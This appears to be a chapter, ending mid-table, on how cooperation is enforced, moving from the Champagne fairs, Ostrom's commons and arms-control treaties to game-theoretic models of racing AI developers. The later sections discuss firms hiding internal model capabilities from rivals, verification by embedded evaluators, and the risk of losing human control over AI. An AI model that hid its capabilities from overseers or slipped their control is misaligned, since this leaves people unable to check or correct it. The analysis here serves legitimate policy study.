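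*What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?* (Edwards and Ogilvie, 2011) finds no private judges in the historical evidence. The counts of Champagne ran four levels of courts, and by the 1170s they had appointed fair-wardens to police the fairs. By the 1260s the wardens could fine and imprison merchants and confiscate their goods. Town and church courts were also available, and foreign merchants chose to use them. Legal historians have also found no evidence of a universal code of merchant law in medieval Europe, and Truth on the Market's *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast* repeats this doubt.

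These courts had little direct power over a merchant who had gone home. After about 1260, the wardens could write to the authorities where a debtor was staying and ask them to make him pay. If at least three letters failed, they could threaten to ban all merchants under that authority from the fairs. In 1299, they asked the mayor of London to arrest a Florentine merchant over a debt. The mayor decided that there was no debt, and the wardens threatened to ban the merchants of London rather than those of Florence, because it was the London court that had failed to act. Such threats often worked slowly, and the London authorities put the wardens off for seven years in all.

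The fairs had flourished for about 80 years before the wardens began using such bans to collect debts. Edwards and Ogilvie suggest that most merchants paid in that period because a debtor could escape the courts only by staying away for good, which meant losing the best market in Europe. This incentive is close to the one in the model. So the archival evidence contradicts the claim that the judges were private, but not the idea that people will obey a court with limited reach to keep access to a market.

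The fairs also show how much depended on the ruler. The counts earned a large income from them, so they had good reason to treat foreign merchants fairly, like the enforcer in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model. In 1285 Champagne passed to the French king Philip IV, who was more interested in money and defeating Flanders. In January 1297 his officials arrested the Flemish merchants at one of the fairs and sold their goods. The courts remained, but merchants could no longer count on the king to respect their property. Tax income from five of the fairs fell from 8,383 livres in 1296 to 3,320 two or three years later, and to 1,760 by about 1310. Edwards and Ogilvie blame royal policy for the initial collapse and wider European wars for making it permanent.

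### Two commons that lasted and one that failed

Elinor Ostrom, whose laboratory experiments tested promises and fines, also collected field studies of shared resources in her book *Governing the Commons* (1990).

One example is the inshore fishery at Alanya, in Turkey, studied by the ecologist Fikret Berkes, where about 100 fishers worked in small boats. They were fighting over the best spots by the early 1970s, and they developed a rotation through about ten years of trial and error. Every September they listed the licensed fishers and the usable fishing sites, which they spaced so that nets at one site did not block fish from the next. They drew lots for starting positions. Each boat moved one site east every day until January and one site west every day after that, so that everyone had a turn at the best sites as the fish migrated.

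This rotation made cheating easy to see. A fisher who took a good site on the wrong day would meet the person whose turn it was, who had the strongest reason to object. Nobody had to pay an inspector, and the fishers settled the few disputes in the local coffeehouse. But Ostrom classed Alanya as fragile because it lacked several features she had found in longer-lived institutions.

In 1483, residents of the Swiss village of Törbel set up an association to regulate their alpine pastures. The anthropologist Robert Netting traced its rules through the village archives. Under a rule from 1517, nobody could send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. Each family's hay therefore limited how many cows it could send, and hay is hard to hide from neighbours. Villagers took the cows up together and counted them on arrival, and the count also determined each family's share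 of the cheese. A local official could fine anyone who sent too many cows and keep half the fine, which gave him a reason to enforce the rule. Outsiders who bought land in the village did not gain grazing rights with it.

Fishers at Bodrum, also in Turkey, faced a problem similar to Alanya's but did not solve it. Small boats competed with larger trawlers and with several other groups with different equipment. National law banned trawlers from fishing near the coast, but officials did not enforce the ban and trawlers fished there anyway. A local cooperative tried to mediate and failed. The users had little in common, newcomers kept arriving, and none of the groups could make the others follow a rule.

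### Ostrom's design principles

Ostrom compared the lasting institutions with the fragile and failed ones and proposed eight *design principles*, features that the lasting ones tended to share:

1. Clear boundaries define the resource and who may use it.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and those who benefit more also contribute more.
3. Most people affected by the rules can help to change them.
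4. Monitors check the resource and its users, and they are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Penalties start small and increase with repeated or serious breaches.
6. Users have a cheap and quick way to settle disputes.
7. The government does not stop users from making their own rules.
8. In larger systems, local groups work within wider ones.

The fourth and fifth principles suit enforcers who, as in the theory, need a reason to act and sometimes make mistakes.

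*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (2010), by Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás, analysed 91 studies that had evaluated the principles, directly or indirectly, and found them well supported. It also recommended splitting three of the principles in two. For example, it separated monitoring how much people take from monitoring the condition of the resource, since a group may do one without the other.

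In *Explaining success and failure in the commons* (2016), Jacopo Baggio and colleagues studied combinations of the eight principles in 69 cases of fishing, forestry and irrigation. Rules that suited local conditions, and a fair match between what people contributed and what they took, were important in all three. Clear boundaries between members and outsiders mattered more for resources that move, such as fish, while monitoring mattered more for those that stay in place, such as forests. This suggests that the principles work better as a checklist than as a recipe.

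### The problem of survivors

Researchers are more likely to find and study institutions that lasted. Suppose 90 out of 100 surviving institutions had monitors. We can learn little from this about the value of monitoring unless we know how many failed institutions had monitors too. If 90 out of 100 failed institutions also had them, monitoring made no difference. Ostrom included failures for this reason, but most failed commons leave no village archive, and an arrangement that collapsed after one season may leave no trace.

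Larger reviews reduce this problem but do not remove it, because they rely on cases that other researchers chose to study. Success may also produce the features that seem to explain it. A prosperous village can afford monitors, and people who already get along can settle disputes more easily. The design principles are therefore better evidence of what lasting institutions look like than of how much any one feature would help a new group.

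The evidence on the merchants has a similar problem. The Geniza preserved letters from people who were still in business and had some connection with one synagogue. Traders who gave up long-distance trade because they could not find honest agents would have written fewer letters.

### How large technology firms compare

Much of this evidence comes from small groups whose members stayed for a long time, could see what others were doing and faced slow change. AI developers share only some of these conditions.

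| Condition | Alanya and Törbel | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Few members | About 100 fishers; one village | A small number of companies |
| Stable membership | A yearly list of licensed fishers; no grazing rights for newcomers | New companies can enter, and some may refuse to join an agreement |
| Visible conduct | Boats and cows in plain sight | Training takes place on private computers |
| Slow change | Ten years of trial and error; rules that lasted for centuries | New models and methods within months |

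The small number of AI companies makes it easier to agree on rules and to work out who broke them. Incomplete membership is a more serious difficulty, because a company that joins an agreement has to worry about those that do not, as the small boats at Bodrum had to worry about the trawlers.

The greatest difference between the Alanya fishery and AI development is how easily rivals can see cheating. The fishers at Alanya caught cheats in the course of their ordinary work. An AI company cannot see what its rivals are training unless they let someone in or leave evidence that outsiders can detect. An agreement among AI developers would therefore need inspectors or technical checks, and the companies would have to trust whoever provided the information.

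Rapid change makes trial and error riskier. If a workable rule takes several years to find, the technology it was meant to control may already be out of date. A mistake at Törbel could damage a pasture, but the villagers could usually correct it the following summer. Developers who fear that a rival could gain a permanent lead have less reason to tolerate an early mistake.

Merchants also needed one another to trade, so a merchant whom others refused to deal with had no business left. An AI developer can keep training models without its rivals' cooperation. Exclusion would deter it only by cutting off something it could not easily replace, such as advanced chips or a large market. Competitors do not usually control these things, so they would need help from suppliers or governments.

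## Treaties between rivals

The wardens of the Champagne fairs could shut out a merchant who ignored them, but no court or police force has that kind of power over a large state. Even so, rival states have signed treaties to limit pollution and weapons, and some lasted for decades. These treaties differ in how members check on one another and in what happens to a state that cheats or stays out.

### Cooperation without a world enforcer

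In *After Hegemony* (1984), the political scientist Robert Keohane disputed the view, common among scholars of international relations in the 1970s, that states cooperated mainly because a dominant power, usually the United States, made it worthwhile. He started from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. States that expect to meet again may still fail to cooperate because they cannot tell what the others are doing, or because they disagree about what counts as a breach.

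Keohane argued that international institutions help with both problems even if they cannot force members to comply. Members can report on their conduct to a common body and agree in advance on what counts as a violation. A meeting place and settled procedures also make later agreements quicker and easier to reach. In successive rounds of world trade talks, for example, governments did not have to renegotiate the basic rules each time.

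Such an institution does not need a high τ, because its members do the punishing themselves. Realist scholars reply that powerful states set up institutions that suit them and would have cooperated anyway.

### Paying to join the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. They destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. This ozone absorbs ultraviolet light, which protects people from skin cancer. All countries benefit when one of them stops using CFCs, so each has a reason to leave the effort to others. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) proved that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma of this kind if they have to enforce the agreement themselves. The limit depends on the problem, and ranges from fewer than three countries to 200 or more.

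Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) gives a trade restriction as the main reason they all joined. Members may not trade CFCs, or products that contain them, with countries outside the treaty.

Lecture notes from Ruhr University Bochum (2021) set out a simplified version of a model by Barrett that shows how such a ban works. Suppose there are 11 similar countries. Each loses 3 more by giving up CFCs than it gains from its own cuts, and trade with each of the other countries is worth 1. Without a trade ban, a country that joins the treaty is worse off by 3 whatever the others do. With a ban, members trade only with members and outsiders only with outsiders. The table leaves out the benefit of other countries' cuts, which a country receives whether or not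 it joins.

| Other countries in the treaty, out of 10 | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 7 |
| 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 10 | 7 | 0 |

The ban turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game with a tipping point. Joining is the better choice for a country only if it expects at least seven others to join.

A second rule dealt with the fear of joining too early. The protocol would take effect only after ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for at least two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption. In the example, suppose the treaty starts once eight countries have ratified, and each country's cuts are worth 1 to every other country. If fewer than seven others ratify, one more ratification changes nothing. If exactly seven do, the eighth country brings the treaty into force and gets 11 (7 from the others' cuts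 and 4 from the table), instead of the 10 it would get without a treaty. If more than seven do, the trade ban makes joining better than staying out. Ratifying therefore never makes a country worse off, however little it trusts the others.

An entry threshold is not enough without the trade ban. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gases, also had a threshold, but Barrett finds that it did little to change countries' behavior. A country that stayed out of Kyoto could trade with members as before.

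A threat to stop trading is often hard to believe because it also hurts the country that carries it out. But these members had their own reason to impose the ban. Without it, CFC factories could have moved to countries outside the treaty and sold their products back to members, undoing some of the members' cuts. The ban thus avoided much of the second-order problem, and Barrett reports that members never had to carry out the threat.

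Poorer countries also needed money to comply. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* reports that India at first resisted joining because it planned to expand its production and use of CFCs. In 1990 the members agreed to set up a Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay developing countries' costs of complying. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. By July 2007 rich countries had paid $2.27 billion into the fund.

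Kyoto's penalty for members was much weaker. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But each country had to agree to its own limit for that period, so it could demand a generous one or refuse to take part. In 2005 Canada's emissions were about 30 per cent above its target, and in 2011 its government announced it would leave the treaty.

Barrett contrasts this with a trade dispute in which the injured party could punish the offender. The United States put tariffs on foreign steel in 2002, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against them. The European Union then prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a state that could decide the next presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start. Retaliation suits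 trade because it falls on the offender, whereas a country that retaliated against a polluter by polluting more would hurt everyone.

### Tracing a banned gas

Members of the Montreal Protocol report their own production and consumption, so a government may fail to report a breach or may not know about it. The case of CFC-11, a gas used to make foam, tested whether anyone else would notice. Production should have almost entirely stopped by 2010. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions had risen by about a quarter since 2012. They had calculated this from air measurements at remote stations.

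Those measurements showed that somebody was probably making CFC-11 again, but not who. A year later, Matthew Rigby and colleagues used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Investigators from a campaigning group had meanwhile found Chinese foam makers who admitted using the gas. The Chinese authorities stepped up enforcement, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level.

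The reporting system missed the breach, and independent scientists took about six years to find it. Such a delay would be dangerous in an arms race, but it did less damage here because a few extra years of emissions gave no country a decisive advantage, and because the government responsible for the factories was willing to act against them. The scientists also did not need permission to sample air that had drifted across a border.

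### Germs and missiles

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but includes no inspections. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. A Soviet leader who considered cheating therefore had little reason to fear discovery or punishment.

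The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the treaty and hid much of it inside Biopreparat, an apparently civilian research organisation. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but had no right to visit the plant. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. The Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, some 17 years after the treaty took effect. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, so its restraint did not depend on trusting the Soviet Union.

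In 1987 the same two rivals signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. Satellites could not check this ban well enough, because the missiles were small and their launchers could move at night. So inspectors from each side visited the other's missile bases, watched missiles being destroyed and kept a permanent watch outside one of its factories.

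The right to inspect ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of having tested a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. After years of fruitless talks the United States withdrew, and the treaty ended in August 2019. The inspections had worked while they lasted, but continuing them might not have prevented the alleged violation, because inspectors had gone only to agreed sites and a state can develop a new missile elsewhere. The United States also had no moderate penalty to impose. It could either tolerate the breach or leave the treaty and so free both sides to build the missiles.

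### How an inspection can reveal secrets

Enemies seldom agree to inspection, even where it could work. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go anywhere, so fear of cheating does not fully explain this. But inspectors also see things unrelated to the treaty. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may show how to attack the base.

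An arms treaty therefore has to meet two requirements. Inspections must find cheating often enough to deter it, but they must not reveal so much that the inspecting side would gain by breaking the deal and using what it had learned. Coe and Vaynman model this mathematically, and a simplified example with invented numbers can illustrate their model. Suppose that secretly arming for a year costs a state 1 and has a 20 per cent chance of success. Success is worth 25 more to the state than keeping the treaty, so its expected gain is 0.2 × 25 − 1, or 4. If the other side detects the attempt before it succeeds, the state loses the treaty, which is worth 10. The expected loss is 0.8 × 10 times the chance of detection, so this chance must be at least 50 per cent to deter cheating.

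If satellites and spies already detect half of all attempts to cheat, the two sides need no inspectors. If satellites and spies detect only 30 per cent, inspections have to raise the rate to 50. A state that can safely allow enough access to raise detection to 60 per cent can sign a treaty. But if it keeps other secrets at the same sites and can't safely allow more than 40 per cent, no treaty will satisfy both sides, even though both would be better off with one.

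In the 1920s, the great powers could limit battleships by treaty without inspectors. Battleships took years to build and were hard to hide, so spies and newspapers were enough to check compliance. But the powers reached no agreement on aircraft, because factories could quickly switch from civilian to military production. Inspectors could have told the two apart, as they had in Germany after the First World War. British officials opposed inspections partly because inspectors would have discovered how few military supplies Britain had, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

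Weapons inspections in the 1990s threatened Iraq's ruler, Saddam Hussein. The office that hid his weapons programmes also guarded him, and his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had placed agents among earlier inspectors. Iraq often blocked visits to these sites, and American officials took this as evidence of hidden weapons. Iraq had in fact suspended its programmes by 1996, but the United States invaded in 2003.

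The INF negotiators limited inspections to protect military secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials later realised that they could not accept the proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would have seen stealth technology and other secrets. The final treaty allowed inspections only at agreed places. At a Soviet missile factory, American inspectors used a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted missiles. The negotiators knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations but judged the risk acceptable.

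Coe and Vaynman write that good enough monitoring removes the need for trust. It does remove the need to trust a rival's promise not to arm, but the inspected state still has to trust its rival not to exploit what the inspectors see. A neutral inspectorate could help by reporting only whether a state had complied. Both sides would then have to believe that the inspectorate would report a breach and that the rival's spies had not infiltrated it. The inspections in Iraq give governments some reason to fear such infiltration.

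### After New START

The last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons was New START, which took effect in 2011. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. The two sides checked compliance through 18 on-site inspections a year and an exchange of data every six months, according to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*

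Checks under New START ended before the treaty expired. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024. In September 2025, President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the limits for one more year, but without verification. President Donald Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang 2026) reports that the United States had not formally replied when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

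Within a week Russia said it would keep to the old limits as long as the United States did, according to Wolf (2026) on Fox News. This is an offer of conditional cooperation, but neither side has a good way to check whether the other is complying. Each can count missile silos and bombers by satellite, but not the warheads on each missile, which inspectors used to check in person.

The Trump administration wants a new agreement that includes China, whose arsenal is smaller but growing. On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, shortly after reports that the three governments were discussing limits on the use of AI in nuclear arsenals. They declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. China avoided committing to three-way negotiations, according to Cole's *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and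 Putin’s Summit* (2026). The next day the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said the meeting could be a starting point but there was no reason to expect formal talks soon, according to Sputnik's *俄副外长：核军控对话近期不会重启* (2026).

The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls the declaration useful but "woefully insufficient". It notes that the three countries have held a formal dialogue on nuclear matters with Britain and France since 2010, with no tangible results on arms control. By early December the three governments had still not begun negotiations. In Keohane's terms, the two largest nuclear powers have lost their main source of shared information and an agreed definition of a breach, and would have to bargain over both again.

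### Would they have done it anyway?

States keep most of their treaties, though they rarely face penalties for breaking them. Some scholars have concluded that enforcement matters little and that most violations come from unclear rules or a lack of money and staff. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, object that states choose which treaties to sign. If they sign only treaties that require little of them, they will comply without any threat of punishment. Downs and his co-authors compare such states to a school orchestra that rehearses less but makes no more mistakes, because it has switched to easier music.

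They suggest judging a treaty by its *depth*, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would otherwise have done. In their model of a tariff agreement, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent without a treaty, and the discount factor δ is 0.95. A threat to suspend cooperation for two periods is enough to support a tariff cut of 5 per cent. Even a threat to end cooperation forever cannot support a cut of more than about 37 per cent. Deeper cuts make cheating more tempting, so they need stronger enforcement.

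Several arms treaties fit this argument. A 1972 American–Soviet agreement froze the number of land-based missile launchers at roughly what each side already had or was building. A second treaty, in 1979, left room for the number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 per cent. World trade rules also support the argument. When governments agreed to much deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also made it harder for a country that broke the rules to block retaliation.

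Downs and colleagues include the Montreal Protocol among the shallow treaties. They cite Barrett's 1994 work, which found that the protocol might have achieved little more than countries would have done separately, and another study, which concluded that polluters had already been willing to make the cuts. CFCs were an easier problem than greenhouse gases. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action*, a later review, points out that companies had reasonable substitutes and most countries stood to gain more than they paid.

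The objection is strongest for the first cuts by rich countries and weaker for what came later. The original protocol required those countries to halve their use of the main CFCs. By 1998 members had tightened or extended the rules seven times, and they eventually agreed to stop production almost completely. India had planned to use more CFCs. Nobody can observe what it would have done without the trade ban and the fund, but its plans are better evidence of the treaty's effect than a high rate of compliance is.

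The INF Treaty is harder to judge. It made a deep cut, removing a whole class of modern missiles. Downs and his co-authors doubt that this can be credited to the treaty, because Soviet politics was changing so much at the time. A reforming government might have given up some of the missiles anyway. But it would have been less likely to give them all up without American cuts in return, and both sides would have been less likely to believe each other without inspectors.

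The Soviet Union signed a ban on germ weapons but kept a programme to develop them. It never intended to comply, since nobody could check. A treaty without verification can therefore attract states that plan to cheat as well as states that would have complied anyway, and the list of signatures does not show which are which.

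## Mathematical models of a race between AI developers

Economists have begun to model the race between AI developers in much the same terms as a race between states, but they disagree about whether the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, where an agreement needs penalties, or an assurance game, where reliable information might be enough. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but doubted anyone could enforce it, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) report in *Racing to Ruin*. Taken at face value, these statements describe an assurance game.

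In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published *Racing to the Precipice*, an early formal model in which teams decide how much safety to give up for speed. The danger depends on how capable the teams are, how hostile they are to one another and how much they know. Each team chooses only once, so the model leaves out whether rivals can see one another slow down and respond. In 2019 Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield discussed the problem without a formal model in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They listed conditions, including trust, that make cooperation between developers more likely. Researchers have since used models to try to work out how much trust is enough.

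### The prize for being first and the cost of a disaster

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) comes from RAND, where Flood and Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma. It models two countries trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking on most tasks of economic or military importance. Each country chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. The first to build AGI receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance of being first is x, which is less than half. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents the risk of catastrophe. The table shows one country's expected payoffs.

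| | Other country keeps to baseline | Other country accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Keeps to baseline** | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| **Accelerates** | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

If a country accelerates while its rival stays at the baseline, its chance of being first rises from 0.5 to 1 − x. The increase is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B) to the country, but accelerating also brings the shared cost c. If the gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, Abraham and colleagues call it a coordination game, and it has the same structure as the assurance game.

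Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, so the gain from accelerating is 2. With a c of 1, T, R, P and S are 7, 6, 5 and 3, which is a prisoner's dilemma. With a c of 3, they are 5, 6, 3 and 1, and a country does best by keeping to the baseline if the other does. These payoffs also determine how much trust it needs. Keeping to the baseline is the better choice when

p ≥ (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c.

With a c of 3, the required p is two thirds. With a c of 10, it is only 0.2.

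The required trust never falls to zero, because accelerating is always the best response to a rival that accelerates. The rival has already exposed both countries to the catastrophe, so c lowers a country's payoff equally whether or not it accelerates, and cancels out of the comparison. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes from a similar cancellation that a larger catastrophe deters nobody in a race where the winner takes nearly everything. It also finds that a larger catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which rational players pursue a project they expect to leave them worse off.

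Abraham and colleagues also let the countries earn money along the way. Suppose there is a chance q in each round that someone builds AGI, which ends the game. Until then, a country earns C per round if both keep to the baseline and F if it alone accelerates. For countries that each choose one pace and stick to it, cooperation is stable when

q/(1 − q) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F.

In the example where c is 1, the term in square brackets is 1. If the baseline earns 0.25 more per round, perhaps because it leaves more computing power for paying customers, the countries can cooperate as long as q is below 0.2, even though a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. Abraham and colleagues keep q fixed. If q rises as the technology matures, cooperation could break down just as AGI gets close, much as it does in the last rounds of a repeated game.

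### Two firms and a safety threshold

Developers can also change speed at any time and react to each other. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this with two firms that can each choose any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A firm's capability is the total progress it has made. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or of public institutions, advances at a fixed speed g, slower than full speed. There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes it, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk can rise as the gap grows.

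A firm's profit rises by α for each unit of its own capability and falls by a smaller amount, β, for each unit of its rival's. When both firms advance by one unit, each firm's profit rises by α − β.

In the simplest case, the yearly hazard has the same value, λ0, at any distance above the threshold. Suppose two firms start level with each other and with the threshold. If both race, their profits grow by α − β a year, but they face the hazard λ0. If both pace, by advancing at the speed of the threshold, their profits grow by only g(α − β), with no risk. Joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing when

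λ0 ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

If g is 0.5 and α − β is 0.1, the hazard has to be at least 0.05, or about 5 per cent a year.

This condition compares what the firms get if both pace with what they get if both race, so it does not by itself show what either would choose. Fudenberg and Koh prove that pacing becomes an equilibrium at the same cutoff. A firm that speeds up gains nothing if its rival notices at once and does the same. But racing remains an equilibrium until the hazard exceeds a higher cutoff, (1 − g)α.

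The two cutoffs differ because slowing down alone costs a firm more than slowing down together. Suppose α is 0.3 and β is 0.2. A firm that slows from full speed to the speed of the threshold gives up 15 percentage points of profit growth a year. If its rival slows as well, the firm regains 10 of those points, because the rival's progress was reducing its profits, and its net loss is 5 points. The next table uses these numbers and a discount rate of 15 per cent a year, and gives values as multiples of a firm's current yearly profit.

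| Yearly hazard above the threshold | Value of joint pacing | Value of joint racing | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10 | 12.5 | Racing only |
| 10% | 10 | 6.7 | Racing and pacing |
| 20% | 10 | 4 | Pacing only |

At a hazard of 3 per cent, both firms prefer the race, and no promise to pace forever would hold. At 10 per cent, both would be better off if both paced, but each should race if it expects the other to, as in an assurance game. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples from this middle region, a firm with a small lead loses only about 1.5 per cent of its expected profits if it slows down while its rival races, but that is enough to make racing the better choice.

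When the hazard is 20 per cent, racing is no longer an equilibrium. A firm in the lead would do better to wait at the threshold for a while, even if its rival never slowed, because it would give up only 15 points of growth to avoid a 20 per cent hazard. Only a leader has this option. If a firm that is level with its rival slows down alone, the rival moves ahead and exposes both to the risk.

Faster safety progress makes cooperation easier. If g were 0.8 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs in the example would fall from 5 and 15 per cent to 2 and 6 per cent, and a hazard of 10 per cent would be enough to rule out the racing equilibrium. The firms in the model cannot change g, but real developers can spend more on safety research.

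The firms also have to start pacing in time. If capability is already well above the threshold, they must pause until safety catches up, and they risk disaster in the meantime. At a hazard of 10 per cent, two evenly matched firms would pause only if they were no more than about 1.6 years of full-speed progress ahead of safety. The pause would last a little over three years. If they were further ahead, they would do better to keep racing, although both would have preferred to pace from the start.

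### Hidden capabilities

Developers often use new models internally before they release them, so their rivals do not see the latest progress. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag between building a model and deploying it. The model earns money, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only once it is deployed.

A firm that secretly speeds up can then build a lead before its rival knows. The rival can start racing once it finds out, but it cannot go faster than full speed, so the cheating firm keeps its lead and the extra profit until a disaster happens. The following table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formula to the example.

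| Yearly hazard above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing is still an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 5% | None |
| 6% | 1.0 years |
| 8% | 3.1 years |
| 10% | 5.8 years |
| 12% | 9.6 years |
| 15% or more | Any lag |

These limits are long only because the example uses slow growth. If every yearly rate, including the hazard, were five times as high, each limit would be a fifth as long. At any speed, secrecy does most harm when the hazard is just high enough to make pacing worthwhile, because the firms would then lose little by going back to racing.

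Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress. An *embedded evaluator*, an outside examiner who works inside a developer with access like an employee's, could shorten or remove the lag. They give METR, an organisation that tests AI models, as an example. But in this version of the model, both firms racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, so an evaluator could make pacing possible without leading the firms to choose it.

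In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that cannot restart once they have stopped, and that learn only after a random delay that the other has stopped. If the average delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. The same firms would both stop in time if each could see immediately when the other stopped.

The model then adds doubt about the rival, which might be a type that never stops. In the special case analysed, the result depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is rational. If this trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it is intermediate, the firms may stop immediately or race until disaster. If it is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

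Faster detection does not always help in this model. A firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped loses little by continuing until it knows, and if both firms wait, neither stops. At intermediate trust, a moderate improvement in detection can therefore destroy the equilibrium in which both stop at once. A larger improvement restores it, because each firm can then count on its rival to respond quickly when it stops. In the earlier calculations with grim trigger, by contrast, faster detection always reduced the trust players needed. The difference matters for a one-time halt, where each developer would prefer to stop second.

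### The dispute over the prisoner's dilemma

People who favour racing often argue that AGI would give whoever controls it a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. On this view, a country should race if its rival does, to avoid being dominated, and if its rival does not, to win.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) disputes this. It represents the case for racing using the payoffs from the running example, then revises those payoffs in two steps.

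| | T (racing alone) | R (neither races) | P (both race) | S (only the rival races) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting the winner's advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

They lower P because a race would leave less time for safety research and could cause a preventive war or the loss of human control over AI. They lower T because a lead might not be large enough to dominate anyone. A rival could steal the leading model, sabotage the computers that train it, or catch up by training on its outputs.

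They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is correct for strict dominance, because a country that is sure its rival will not race gets 3 whether or not it races. But in the last row of the table, racing is never worse than not racing, and it is better if the rival races. Its expected advantage is 1 − p, so any doubt about the rival makes racing the better choice.

Their written argument is stronger than their table, which subtracts the dangers only when both countries race. A country racing alone could also lose control of its AI. If they had lowered T even slightly to reflect this, the result would have been an assurance game. They also argue that the decision to race can be self-fulfilling, because it gives rivals a new reason to race. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival were certain to race, because they think no rival is.

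Other models support the opposite view. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that if the market is large enough, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. That developers are racing is therefore weak evidence that they think the risk is small. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China. Cooperation produces the most economic growth in the model, but the dominant policy is for each country to sabotage the other. Powerful new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of a first strike make the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse or loss of control.

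Much of this dispute stems from different beliefs about disaster. Suppose a disaster would reduce each of two developers' payoffs by 20, and that it happens with probability d if either races. Subtracting this expected loss of 20d from the payoffs in the running example gives the following matrix.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
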